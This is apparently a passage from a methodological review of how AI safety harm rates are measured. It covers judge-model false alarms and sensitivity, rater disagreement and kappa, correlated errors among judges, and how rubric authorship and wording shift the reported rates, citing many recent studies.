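The lower the true harm rate, the more specific a judge has to be. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful and a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million answers, it will catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, or about eleven false alarms for each correct flag. The observed harm rate will be 0.11%, about eleven times the true rate.

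Correcting this would take an extremely precise estimate of specificity. People would have to label about 400,000 harmless answers to bring its standard error down to 0.005 percentage points, half the true harm rate. With 1,000 labels, the standard error would be 0.1 percentage points, ten times the true harm rate.

It is much easier to have people check the roughly 1,090 flagged answers. If the reviewers are reliable, this removes the false alarms, but it doesn't find the ten harmful answers that the judge missed. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged answers would almost certainly contain none of those ten, so finding no harmful answers in it would be weak evidence that none exist.

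Online platforms already face this problem with content posted by users. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The team calculates that if 0.1% of views involve violating content and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its detections will be false. They therefore tune their prompts mainly to reduce false alarms. As a rule of thumb, they apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. Their reviewers find that the false alarms are mostly borderline material rather than clearly harmless posts, so an inflated rate can still reflect a real problem, though one outside the written policy's definition.

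Low sensitivity lowers the measured defect rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught only about 20% of the kinds of defect in a company's AI agents. If a judge caught 20% of defective cases, raised no false alarms and reported defects in 10% of all cases, the true rate would be 50%. The paper offers this only as an illustration, because it measured sensitivity by kind of defect rather than by individual case. In one of its tests the judge reported no defects, which gave almost no information about how many there were.

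### Judges on answers to adversarial prompts

Developers usually validate safety judges on ordinary harmful and harmless answers, but safety researchers often use them to grade answers to prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the judges still work on such answers. They collected answers from four open models to 100 harmful requests, asked directly or altered by one of several automated methods. People then rated 6,642 answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful.

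The raters saw only answers that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful. They agreed with it on 1,437 answers (22%) and rated the other 5,205 (78%) as harmless, which makes those flags false alarms by the human standard. The paper swaps these two percentages.

The team then tested four other judges on a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and method. The judges' overall accuracies were between about 50% and 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the answers. For direct requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% on answers from a larger Gemma model. Changing the score at which a judge flags an answer didn't solve the problem, because harmful and harmless answers received similar scores.

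This is strong evidence that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't carry over to adversarial ones. But the figure of 50 to 60% measures judges' accuracy only on the answers left after filtering by the first judge, not on everything a model writes. The filtering removed most plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and kept the harmless answers that had fooled the first judge. Other judges with similar weaknesses will do particularly badly on the answers that remain.

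The filtering also means that the study could not measure missed harms, since no one labelled the answers that the first judge passed. This affects how far its corrected success rates can be trusted. Schwinn and colleagues multiply the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. That removes false alarms, but the full correction also divides by sensitivity:

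h = p × precision / Se.

In the earlier example, multiplying the observed rate of 8% by the precision of about 40% gives 3.2%, and dividing that by the sensitivity of 0.85 recovers the true rate of 3.75%. Precision falls as harm becomes rarer, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so an evaluator can't safely reuse a precision estimate from another model or set of prompts.

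False alarms matter more when the estimand is whether any of several attempts produces harm. If they occur independently, a judge with a specificity of 99% will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 63% of the time. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, a method that makes many attempts at each request had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after correcting for the judge's precision. Much of its apparent advantage came from the additional false alarms that more attempts produce.

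They recommend collecting several flagged answers to each request instead of counting the first flag as a success. This helps if the false alarms are random. But if a judge consistently misreads answers to a particular request, further flags will repeat the same mistake. In this study, even when different judges agreed almost unanimously, they were sometimes wrong.

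## Disagreement between graders

Two people may label the same answer differently under the same rubric. One may have been careless, one may be stricter and flag more of everything, or they may disagree about whether something, such as a joke about a religion, is harmful. Only carelessness is grader noise around one true label. A difference in strictness keeps affecting the score as long as the same people do the rating, and a difference in values would remain even if everyone rated carefully.

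An evaluator can partly separate carelessness from strictness as causes of disagreement by asking the same people to rate some answers twice. Careless raters will contradict themselves, while strict raters will flag more answers than their colleagues both times. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work arguing that disagreement about an item usually comes from different perspectives or ambiguity in the item rather than noise.

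### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of answers on which two graders agree. But graders who flag very little will agree on most answers by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader handed out labels at random at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

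Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 answers as harmful, with five flagged by both. They agree on 5 harmful and 85 harmless answers, so p_o is 0.90. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the answers, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each had flagged half of the answers, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), a study of search in engineering documents, also reports different kappas at nearly the same agreement. One pair of raters agreed on 76.7% of items and had a kappa of 0.51, while another pair agreed on 77.2% and had a kappa of 0.36.

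Kappa can still hide disagreement about borderline answers. Suppose two graders review 1,000 answers, of which 950 are plainly harmless and 50 are borderline. They pass all 950 and each toss a coin for every borderline answer. They will agree on about 97.5% of answers, with a kappa of 0.49, even though they agree on the borderline ones only by chance. Adding 50 blatantly harmful answers that both graders flag would raise kappa to 0.82. Evaluators should therefore calculate agreement separately for borderline answers, preferably ones that another grader has picked out.

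Other reliability statistics also depend on the mix of answers being graded. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge model that gave the wrong verdict on 4.72% of checklist items. KR-20, a measure of how consistently the items rank the answers, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

With judge models, agreement can also change from run to run. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had three judges pick the best of several answers 100 times, changing only the random seed. Agreement ranged from 0.167 to 1.00, though half of the runs fell between 0.395 and 0.469.

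### The DICES dataset

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to show how opinion is distributed. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports far more ratings per item, for conversations of up to five turns in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part, 173 raters in India and the United States supplied 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations. In the other, 123 American raters each answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations for all 350 conversations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater.

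Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 still disagreed often. It is hard to say how much of that disagreement was opinion, and they acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design needs more work. Their filter could also have removed someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe.

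Trust and safety experts and crowd raters labelled the same 350 conversations, and the experts' label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the experts' label was unsafe and the crowd's was safe, and in 4% it was the reverse. The harm rate would therefore be 26 percentage points lower using the crowd's majority vote than using the experts' labels. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, because these conversations were deliberately provocative. Having too few raters can hardly explain the gap, since each conversation had more than 100 ratings.

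### More items or more raters

An evaluator with a fixed budget of ratings has to choose between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item. Homan and colleagues simulated this choice using seven datasets. They found that five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common metrics, and that collecting as many as 100 per item, with correspondingly fewer items, could make results more reproducible.

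Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, repeated the exercise for categorical labels. They simulated one model whose responses followed the same distribution as the human ratings and another with some noise mixed in, and looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reveal the difference. On DICES with 30% noise, comparing majority labels took 1,000 ratings, one per conversation, while comparing the full spread of labels took 500, with 80 per conversation. For every dataset, at least one metric needed no more than 1,000 ratings, and this minimum almost always involved more than ten ratings per item.

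Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from these results that, as a rule of thumb, more items help most when the aim is to match the majority vote, and more raters when it is to capture the range of opinion. The rule is reasonable, but 500 ratings at 80 per conversation cover only about six conversations. Six were enough in the simulation because every conversation came from the same distribution and the noise affected them all in the same way, but six real conversations couldn't represent the harms a safety evaluation has to cover.

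These simulations also treat ratings of different items as unrelated, although one person usually rates many. If the same R raters score all n items, the variance of the average score is

Var = σ²_item / n + σ²_rater / R + σ²_rest / (nR).

The middle term comes from differences in how strict raters are, and it shrinks only with more raters. For example, if the share of answers flagged has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across raters, using five raters adds a standard error of 10/√5 ≈ 4.5 points, no matter how many answers they rate.

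*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of tracking raters across items. Besides DICES, it used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments with toxicity ratings from 17,280 people. The comments were grouped into batches of 20, and the same raters scored every comment in a batch. The table gives the smallest number of ratings needed to detect a 30% perturbation of one model's responses, with the number per item in brackets.

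| Dataset | Tracks raters across items | Comparing majority labels | Comparing the spread of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | No | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) |
| DICES | Yes | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxicity | No | 500 (1) | 500 (9) |
| Toxicity | Yes, within batches | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) |

Tracking raters raised the total for toxicity and, for DICES, the number of ratings per item needed to compare the spread. The best number for that comparison could be above 100, the most the team tested. Even without tracking, majority labels on DICES needed 40 ratings per item, so one rater per item isn't always best for a majority vote.

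A 30% perturbation is a large difference between models. At 20%, with raters tracked, even 50,000 ratings weren't enough to distinguish the models by their majority labels on DICES. Because the simulated models give as many responses per item as the human raters do, these rating counts don't translate directly into a number of people to hire.

In translation research, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. It had only three ratings per document, so it could not test the effect of many ratings per document. To estimate an average harm rate, a sensible design is to spread many answers over many raters and have a large group rate a smaller subset to show how far opinions differ.

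### Majority vote or reported spread

The number of raters an evaluator needs depends on whether the result is a majority verdict or a distribution of opinion. Suppose 40% of raters flag each of model A's answers, while all raters flag the same 40% of model B's answers and none flag the rest. By majority vote, the harm rate is 0% for model A and 40% for model B, but the average share of raters who flag an answer is 40% for both.

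The best argument for majority vote is that developers often face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to block an answer. A dissenting rater may have misread the rubric, and a vote among several careful raters removes most careless errors. The vote also produces the single reference label that evaluators need to measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Korn and Welty argue that subjective matters such as harmful intent don't have one right label. A 51–49 split and a unanimous verdict produce the same majority label. That label also hides the people who object, who may be the ones an answer would hurt. For this reason, Aroyo and colleagues describe differences between raters as diversity and do not assume that evaluators should remove them.

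For a legal threshold, majority vote is the better choice if the graders know the law, because they are judging whether an answer meets a definition and each case needs one verdict. A majority of the general public would be a poor substitute, since crowd raters in DICES passed many conversations that experts considered unsafe under their guidelines. Disagreement among trained graders is still worth reporting because it may show where the definition is unclear.

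To support a claim about how a diverse public would judge the answers, an evaluation must model the spread of opinion among raters. It could estimate the average share of adults who would find an answer harmful and the share of answers that at least a quarter of adults would flag. Evaluators then have to treat raters as a random factor and make sure they represent the public in question. The 104 DICES raters don't represent the American public without reweighting, because the team recruited for balance between groups and 49 of the raters belonged to Generation Z. Evaluators also have to estimate raters' carelessness from repeated ratings, or they will report some of it as diversity of opinion.

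### Strict and lenient judge models

Judge models differ in strictness too. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models grade one another's answers and their own on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 general two-turn questions with scores from 1 to 10, and MindEval has 50 simulated mental health sessions with scores from 1 to 5. For each model under test, the score from judge ℓ for answer j to scenario i is

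X_ijℓ = μ + α_i + β_ij + γ_ℓ + ε_ijℓ.

Here μ is the panel's average score, α_i is the effect of the scenario and β_ij is the random variation between answers. The judge's overall leniency compared with the panel is γ_ℓ. Everything else goes into ε_ijℓ, including a judge's disagreement with the others about particular scenarios or answers. With n scenarios, m answers to each, and K judges drawn from a panel of K_tot, the variance of the average score is

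Var(X̄) = σ²_α / n + σ²_β / (nm) + σ²_ε / (nmK) + (σ²_γ / K) × (K_tot − K) / (K_tot − 1).

As with human raters, adding scenarios and answers doesn't reduce the last term, which represents a judge's overall strictness. This term made up more than 94% of the variance on MT-Bench with one judge and one answer per scenario. The choice of judge contributed a standard deviation of 0.58 points to GPT-5.2's score, while all other sources together contributed 0.13.

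The variance from differences in judges' average strictness disappears if all five judges on the panel grade every answer, but this takes five times as many judge calls as using one judge. CyclicJudge rotates the judges, so that the first grades one answer, the second grades the next, and so on through the panel. Each judge grades an equal share, so their average offsets from the panel mean cancel. For example, if a panel's three judges would flag 2%, 4% and 6% of a model's answers, rotating them gives about 4% with only one judge call per answer. The scenarios must be in random order so that no judge gets all the questions of one kind.

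With five judge calls per scenario on MT-Bench, rotating judges reduced the variance by 27 to 40% compared with picking a judge at random for each answer. This figure excludes the variance between scenarios, which is the same under both methods. For claims about new scenarios, the published variance components imply a reduction of only about 8 to 14%.

Rotation also made the ranking more stable. The top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of repetitions with a single judge, 33% with random judges, 27% with all five judges on each answer and 20% with rotation. On MindEval, the top model differed 20% of the time with a single judge and never with the three methods that used several judges.

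Rotation cancels each judge's average offset. Disagreement about particular items remains, although it shrinks with more gradings, and any bias the whole panel shares stays in μ. The result applies only to these five judges. If they are meant to represent a wider set of judges, then by the same estimates the choice of panel still adds an error of about 0.3 points to GPT-5.2's MT-Bench score.

Evaluators can't fix the problem with one permanent adjustment per judge either, because Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check a judge against human ratings on a given task. If the judge's scores are shifted but separate good answers from bad ones about as widely as people's scores do, the judge is merely stricter or more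 lenient than people.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A vote among judges corrects individual mistakes only if the judges tend to make different ones. Three judges that are each right 90% of the time would reach a wrong majority verdict on 2.8% of answers if their errors were independent. But if all three misread the same 5% of answers, the majority will be wrong at least 5% of the time, and adding more judges that misread those answers won't help.

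Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The reference label was the majority vote of 100 people. With an average correlation of 0.39 between the judges' errors, the design-effect formula gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 effective judges.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had kept the same individual error patterns but made their errors independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have predicted fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

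Stronger judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested five open models with two prompts each. These ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93% of the time on a general benchmark, but their errors correlated at 0.56. On pairs of answers from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 68% of the safety pairs, no better than the 71% average for a single judge.

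Some of this correlation may come from the reference labels. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge errs independently on another 4% of items. The judges will appear to be 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will correlate at about 0.46 because each wrong label counts against every judge that answered correctly. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation for the open judges. But those judges were right only 63% of the time, so this result is weak evidence about much more accurate judges. On the safety pairs, the judges may also share a standard that differs from the human annotators'.

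Judge models can make the same mistakes because they learn from overlapping text and go through similar further training, which can give them the same misconceptions and preferences about answers. If they all learned to treat a disclaimer as a sign of safety, they would all pass a harmful answer that begins with one.

The exact cause of the correlated errors is unclear. Errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's own Gemini models (0.40), so using several providers does not guarantee independence. Further training on preferences slightly reduced the correlation between three open models' errors. Combining six leading models with five open ones helped more, raising the effective number of judges on the safety pairs from 2.0 to 3.1 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%.

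Counting correlated votes as independent observations is a form of pseudoreplication, and it can change conclusions. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers from one part of the general benchmark and counted the votes of the ten open judges. In 28% of these samples, the difference was significant when all 1,000 votes were treated as independent but not when the test used one observation per pair.

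Agreement between judges can't replace a check against human labels, and sometimes the human labels are also unreliable. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models judged how far research questions had been resolved, and the two sets of human labels had a kappa of only 0.17. Every pair of models agreed more closely with each other than any model did with a human, but without reliable human labels the study could not establish whether the models were right.

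## Who wrote the rubric and how it is worded

Even when graders agree with one another, a different rubric could have halved or doubled the harm rate they report. Whoever writes a rubric defines what counts as harm, sets a threshold for how much of it an answer may contain, and words both for the grader. The definition and the threshold determine what the harm rate measures. The wording often affects the result too, though it shouldn't.

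### One answer under several definitions

Suppose a user asks a model how to get into a neighbour's locked house. The model declines to help, but adds that most front doors have pin tumbler locks, which open when a row of small pins lines up, and that the neighbour is an idiot for not buying a better lock.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, counts an answer as harmful if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. By that definition the answer passes, because the remark about locks is too general to help a burglar and the insult isn't information. In its 2023 tests of Claude 2, Anthropic counted answers that were more harmful than a fixed refusal. This answer would probably fail that test, since a plain refusal would neither describe the lock nor insult anyone.

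The threshold can also change while the definition stays the same. Weng and colleagues, who tested judge models on records of AI agents, wrote a strict and a lenient version of one safety policy. Both cover the same risks, but the strict version prohibits "any violation" and the lenient version only "clear and significant violations". If the policy prohibited helping burglars, a judge would probably fail the answer under the strict version and pass it under the lenient one.

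Each of five judges scored 200 records under both versions of the policy. The share each judge labeled unsafe was 32 to 70.5 percentage points lower under the lenient version, and all but one of the 516 changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe. The effect would probably be smaller in routine grading, where fewer records are ambiguous.

To measure the effect of phrasing alone, Weng and colleagues used a language model to restructure sentences, swap synonyms or move exceptions to the front of the policy. Three annotators confirmed that the meaning had not changed. Beyond the changes that occur when a judge is rerun, these rewrites flipped no verdicts for GPT-5.6 Sol and up to 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Moving the exceptions flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones, but in their figures,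 changing the threshold has a much larger effect than rewording.

When a rubric doesn't state the threshold, each judge applies its own. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, two successive models from one family graded the severity of the same 171 test items without a rubric, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). A written rubric gave the models a common standard but also shifted the grades towards "critical".

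### Twelve wordings of one definition

Zhang studied phrasing in more detail with 12 judge prompts that all use the definition of harm given above. Half of the prompts tell the judge to assess an answer claim by claim, and the other half ask for one overall assessment. Within each half, some prompts describe the judge as an experienced safety expert and others give it no persona. Each of the four combinations has three wordings.

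One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied all 12 prompts to six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, producing 28,812 judgments.

| Model tested | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate | Difference (points) | Largest difference from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
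| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The last column compares only prompts with the same structure and persona choice, so most of the variation came from rewording. For example, DeepSeek's harm rate was 20.3% under the system prompt "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% under "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

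For five of the six models, the third wording gave the highest harm rate in all four combinations. Zhang suggests that the persona in this wording, a "seasoned content safety specialist", may have made the judge stricter. The persona can't be the whole explanation, because half of the prompts with the third wording don't have one. A shift this consistent looks more like a lower threshold for harm than random noise. Zhang does not report an independent check that the prompts mean the same thing, so the wordings may differ in meaning as well as style.

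The effect was also concentrated in copyright requests, whose harm rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it can account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the six models' average harm rate varied. This estimate is rough because the paper's category averages imply an overall harm rate of 9.4%, while its model averages imply 12.2%.

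Zhang attributes the sensitivity to answers whose harmfulness is open to interpretation, such as paraphrases of protected text. The definition may also contribute. It covers information that enables a harmful act, but with copyright the answer itself may be the infringement, so the judge has to decide how the definition applies. The harassment results did not vary because the judge never flagged an answer in that category. The models may have refused all 25 requests, or the judge may not have counted an abusive message as "actionable information".

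The ranking of the six models was fairly stable. Rankings from two prompts had an average Kendall's τ of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. DeepSeek had the highest harm rate under every prompt, and MiniMax had the lowest under 11 of the 12 prompts and tied with GPT-4.1 under the other. The middle of the ranking was less stable. When Zhang resampled the requests, at least two prompts produced different orders for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet in 84% of the resamples. MiniMax's claim to the lowest harm rate was also less secure than the paper's text suggests, because its order relative to GPT-4.1 changed between prompts in 52% of the resamples.

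A standard deviation can be compared directly to a standard error, but these differences can't, because a range grows as researchers try more prompts. The standard deviation of DeepSeek's harm rate across the 12 prompts, calculated from Zhang's results, is 8.8 points. The standard error from having only 400 requests is about 2.2 points if the requests are independent.

The study has no human labels, so it can't show which prompt is closest to the truth. Each model answered each request only once at temperature zero, which leaves out generation variance, and the judge gave each verdict only once. Zhang also excluded the 4.6% of verdicts that the software couldn't read. A check of whether the exclusion mattered gives little reassurance, because its baseline results differ from those in the main analysis (a difference of 6.4 points for GLM-5 instead of 18.6).

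### Why wording can matter for one judge and not on average

Messing found almost no effect of wording in an analysis of AILuminate, another safety benchmark. With five judge prompts and three judges, wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score. But wording and judge acting together accounted for 12.4%. A simple example shows how both can be true:

| | Wording A | Wording B |
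|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 10% harmful | 20% harmful |
| Judge 2 | 20% harmful | 10% harmful |
| Average | 15% harmful | 15% harmful |

Wording has no effect on the average, yet an evaluator who uses only judge 1 would see the harm rate double. For a single judge, the variance due to wording is

Var(wording, one judge) = σ²_wording + σ²_wording×judge.

Zhang used one judge, so the differences in the table of six models include both terms. Messing's figure of less than 0.5% covers only the first.

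Other evidence also suggests that judges react differently to the same edit. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added context and examples to rubrics for grading school essays. For word choice in one set of essays, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with human raters (τ) from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.55 to 0.51. In the study by Weng and colleagues, each judge changed its verdicts on a largely different set of records.

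The answers also differed between the two studies. About 94% of the AILuminate items were safe, mostly unambiguously so, which left few verdicts that rewording could change. In Zhang's data, wording likewise had little effect on GPT-4.1 and MiniMax, the two models with the fewest flagged answers. Messing also requires all wordings to keep the same rubric and scoring method, which would rule out comparing claim-by-claim prompts with overall ones. That restriction can't explain the whole conflict, because rewording alone moved DeepSeek's harm rate by 20.1 points. Finally, a share of variance depends on the size of the other components, so the 0.5% in one study and the 24 points in the other measure different quantities.

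This explanation fits both results, but neither study tests it directly. Zhang ran a second experiment with three judges. GLM-5 flagged 14.2% of answers, and the other two flagged 7.9% and 8.6%. However, GLM-5 judged all the prompts with the third wording and no others. When Claude Sonnet was the only judge, those prompts gave an average harm rate of 17.0% and the rest gave 9.7%, so the wording could explain GLM-5's higher rate. Running all 12 prompts with each judge would separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording.

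Rubric wording can shift several judges in the same direction, so using more than one may not cancel its effect. When Weng and colleagues put the conditions for a safe verdict before those for an unsafe one, three of their four main judges shifted towards "safe".

### Rubrics by different authors

The studies so far varied a rubric that one team had written. Different authors, working independently, may also choose different definitions and thresholds.

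Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, collected rubrics from two clinicians for each of 823 medical encounters. A judge model used each rubric to score ten AI-written notes per encounter. In the later experiments, the rankings from the two clinicians' rubrics had a Kendall's τ between 0.38 and 0.43. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means the two rubrics put 30% of the pairs of notes in opposite orders. Judge noise can explain little of this disagreement, since scoring a note again with the same rubric typically gave the same result.

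Some features of the study probably raised the agreement. Every rubric had to include criteria on completeness and repetition, and clinicians could start from a draft. The team, led by the company that makes the note-writing system, also kept only rubrics that reproduced the writer's own choice of best and worst note. However, the median score in these experiments was about 95%, so many rankings depended on small differences.

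Rubrics written by OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the clinicians' rubrics slightly better (0.42 to 0.46) than the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. Model-written rubrics had agreed less well in earlier experiments. The team attributes the change partly to the models writing better rubrics and partly to the high scores, which left less to rank.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, had seven general-purpose models write rubrics for 700 queries that already had expert rubrics. Of the queries, 300 came from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians, and the rest covered finance, law and research. The team used each rubric to rank eight answers per query. The average correlation between the rankings from a model's rubrics and those from the expert rubrics ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 across the models. The study used one expert rubric per query,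 so it can't show whether a second expert's rubric would have agreed with the first any better than the models' rubrics did.

The rubrics also differ in how much they cover. According to *Rubricon* (2026), expert rubrics in HealthBench average 14.7 criteria, while automated methods produced averages from 7.9 to 24.1 on the same dataset. A missing criterion can't lower a score, and each criterion in a short rubric usually carries more weight.

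It is unclear whether people or models write better rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 pairs of answers. The pairs come from *RubricBench* (2026), which deliberately favours cases where length or formatting makes the worse answer look better. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), human-written rubrics for research questions won 28% of their comparisons, while those from the paper's own automated method won 70%.

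Even one author may write different rubrics for the same task. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to write rubrics for coding tasks. They warn that rubrics generated independently may cover different requirements, so they compare only the rankings that different rubrics produce, not the scores. A study that collects one rubric per author can't separate this variation from lasting differences between authors.

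Differences between rubrics may also be larger than the scores suggest, because judges don't always follow the rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria in 1,000 HealthBench conversations while keeping the answers the same. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed every verdict. The small model Qwen2.5-7B did so for only 17% of one model's answers and 32% of another's. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since another small model wrote them, though the team checked them by hand. Larger judges can have a similar problem. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), frontier models scored mathematical proofs about the same under a general expert rubric as under one that penalised advanced methods.

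### How to measure the effect of authorship in safety

These studies cover health, finance, law, research and coding, where many criteria describe what a good answer should include. A safety rubric mostly describes what an answer must not include, so differences between rubric writers could be larger or smaller than in these studies.

To measure it, researchers could give ten safety specialists the same short policy and ask each to write two rubrics, several weeks apart. Three judges would then apply all 20 rubrics to the same 500 stored answers. This would take 30,000 judgments, about as many as Zhang collected. The harm rate from author a's version v, according to judge j, would be

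h_avj = μ + A_a + V_v(a) + J_j + (AJ)_aj + e_avj,

where μ is the overall average, A_a is the author's lasting effect, V_v(a) is the difference between that author's versions, and J_j is the judge's strictness. The term (AJ)_aj allows a judge to react unusually to one author's rubrics, and e_avj is whatever remains. Since every rubric applies to the same answers, prompt-sampling and generation variance can't cause the differences between authors. If two rubrics by the same person differ as much as two by different people, who writes the rubric matters less than the fact that someone has to write it again.

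A second group of ten authors could receive a complete definition and threshold and choose only the phrasing. If harm rates varied much less across their rubrics than across the first group's, differences in definition and threshold would explain most of the first group's spread. Human raters should also apply each rubric to some of the answers, in case the judges ignore differences that people would notice. With ten authors per group, the estimated standard deviation between authors would still be uncertain by about a quarter.

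### Which choices to fix

Researchers can treat rubric authors as a random factor if those authors represent a real population. For a claim about what doctors consider unsafe, they could ask each doctor in a sample of licensed doctors to write a rubric. But a developer's policy team or the researchers who built the benchmark usually write the safety rubric. They are not sampled from a population, and nobody can list all the other people who might have written it.

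Mixing different kinds of author would not solve this problem. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that experts based their criteria on specialist knowledge, while lay users focused on what they needed to know and how they wanted it presented. The variation between authors would therefore depend on how many of each the researchers recruited.

Gerek and colleagues suggest treating the criteria, rather than the rubric writers, as the sample. They define the population as all the requirements that a maintainer familiar with the code would set, and treat each rubric as a sample of them. This makes clear that leaving out a requirement is an error. But the AI agent that writes the rubrics doesn't select requirements at random, so every version it writes might omit the same one, and the variation between versions would not reveal the omission.

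For most safety claims, the definition and threshold should be fixed and published, because they determine what "harmful" means in the claim. Averaging the harm rates from a strict and a lenient policy would give a number that describes neither. An evaluator who is unsure which threshold readers need can report both rates. Explaining the choices also helps. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its authors wrote and weighted criteria without a transparent rationale.

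Phrasing is usually a random factor, because a claim that 4% of answers contain specific, actionable information about causing harm is not meant to depend on one sentence in the judge's prompt. Evaluators can write several versions, have annotators confirm that they mean the same thing, as Weng and colleagues did, and average the results. If results varied across wordings as much as they did for DeepSeek in Zhang's study, averaging over four independent wordings would reduce the standard deviation from 8.8 to 4.4 points. To find out which wording is right, people should label a sample of the answers, including those on which the versions disagree.

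Evaluators should choose the wordings before they see any results. Someone who tried all of Zhang's prompts with DeepSeek as the judge and reported only the most favourable result would publish a harm rate of 13.3%, about half the average of 26.2%. Publishing the exact prompt would let others reproduce that figure, but it would only support a claim about that judge and that wording.

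## Whether the tested prompts resemble real use

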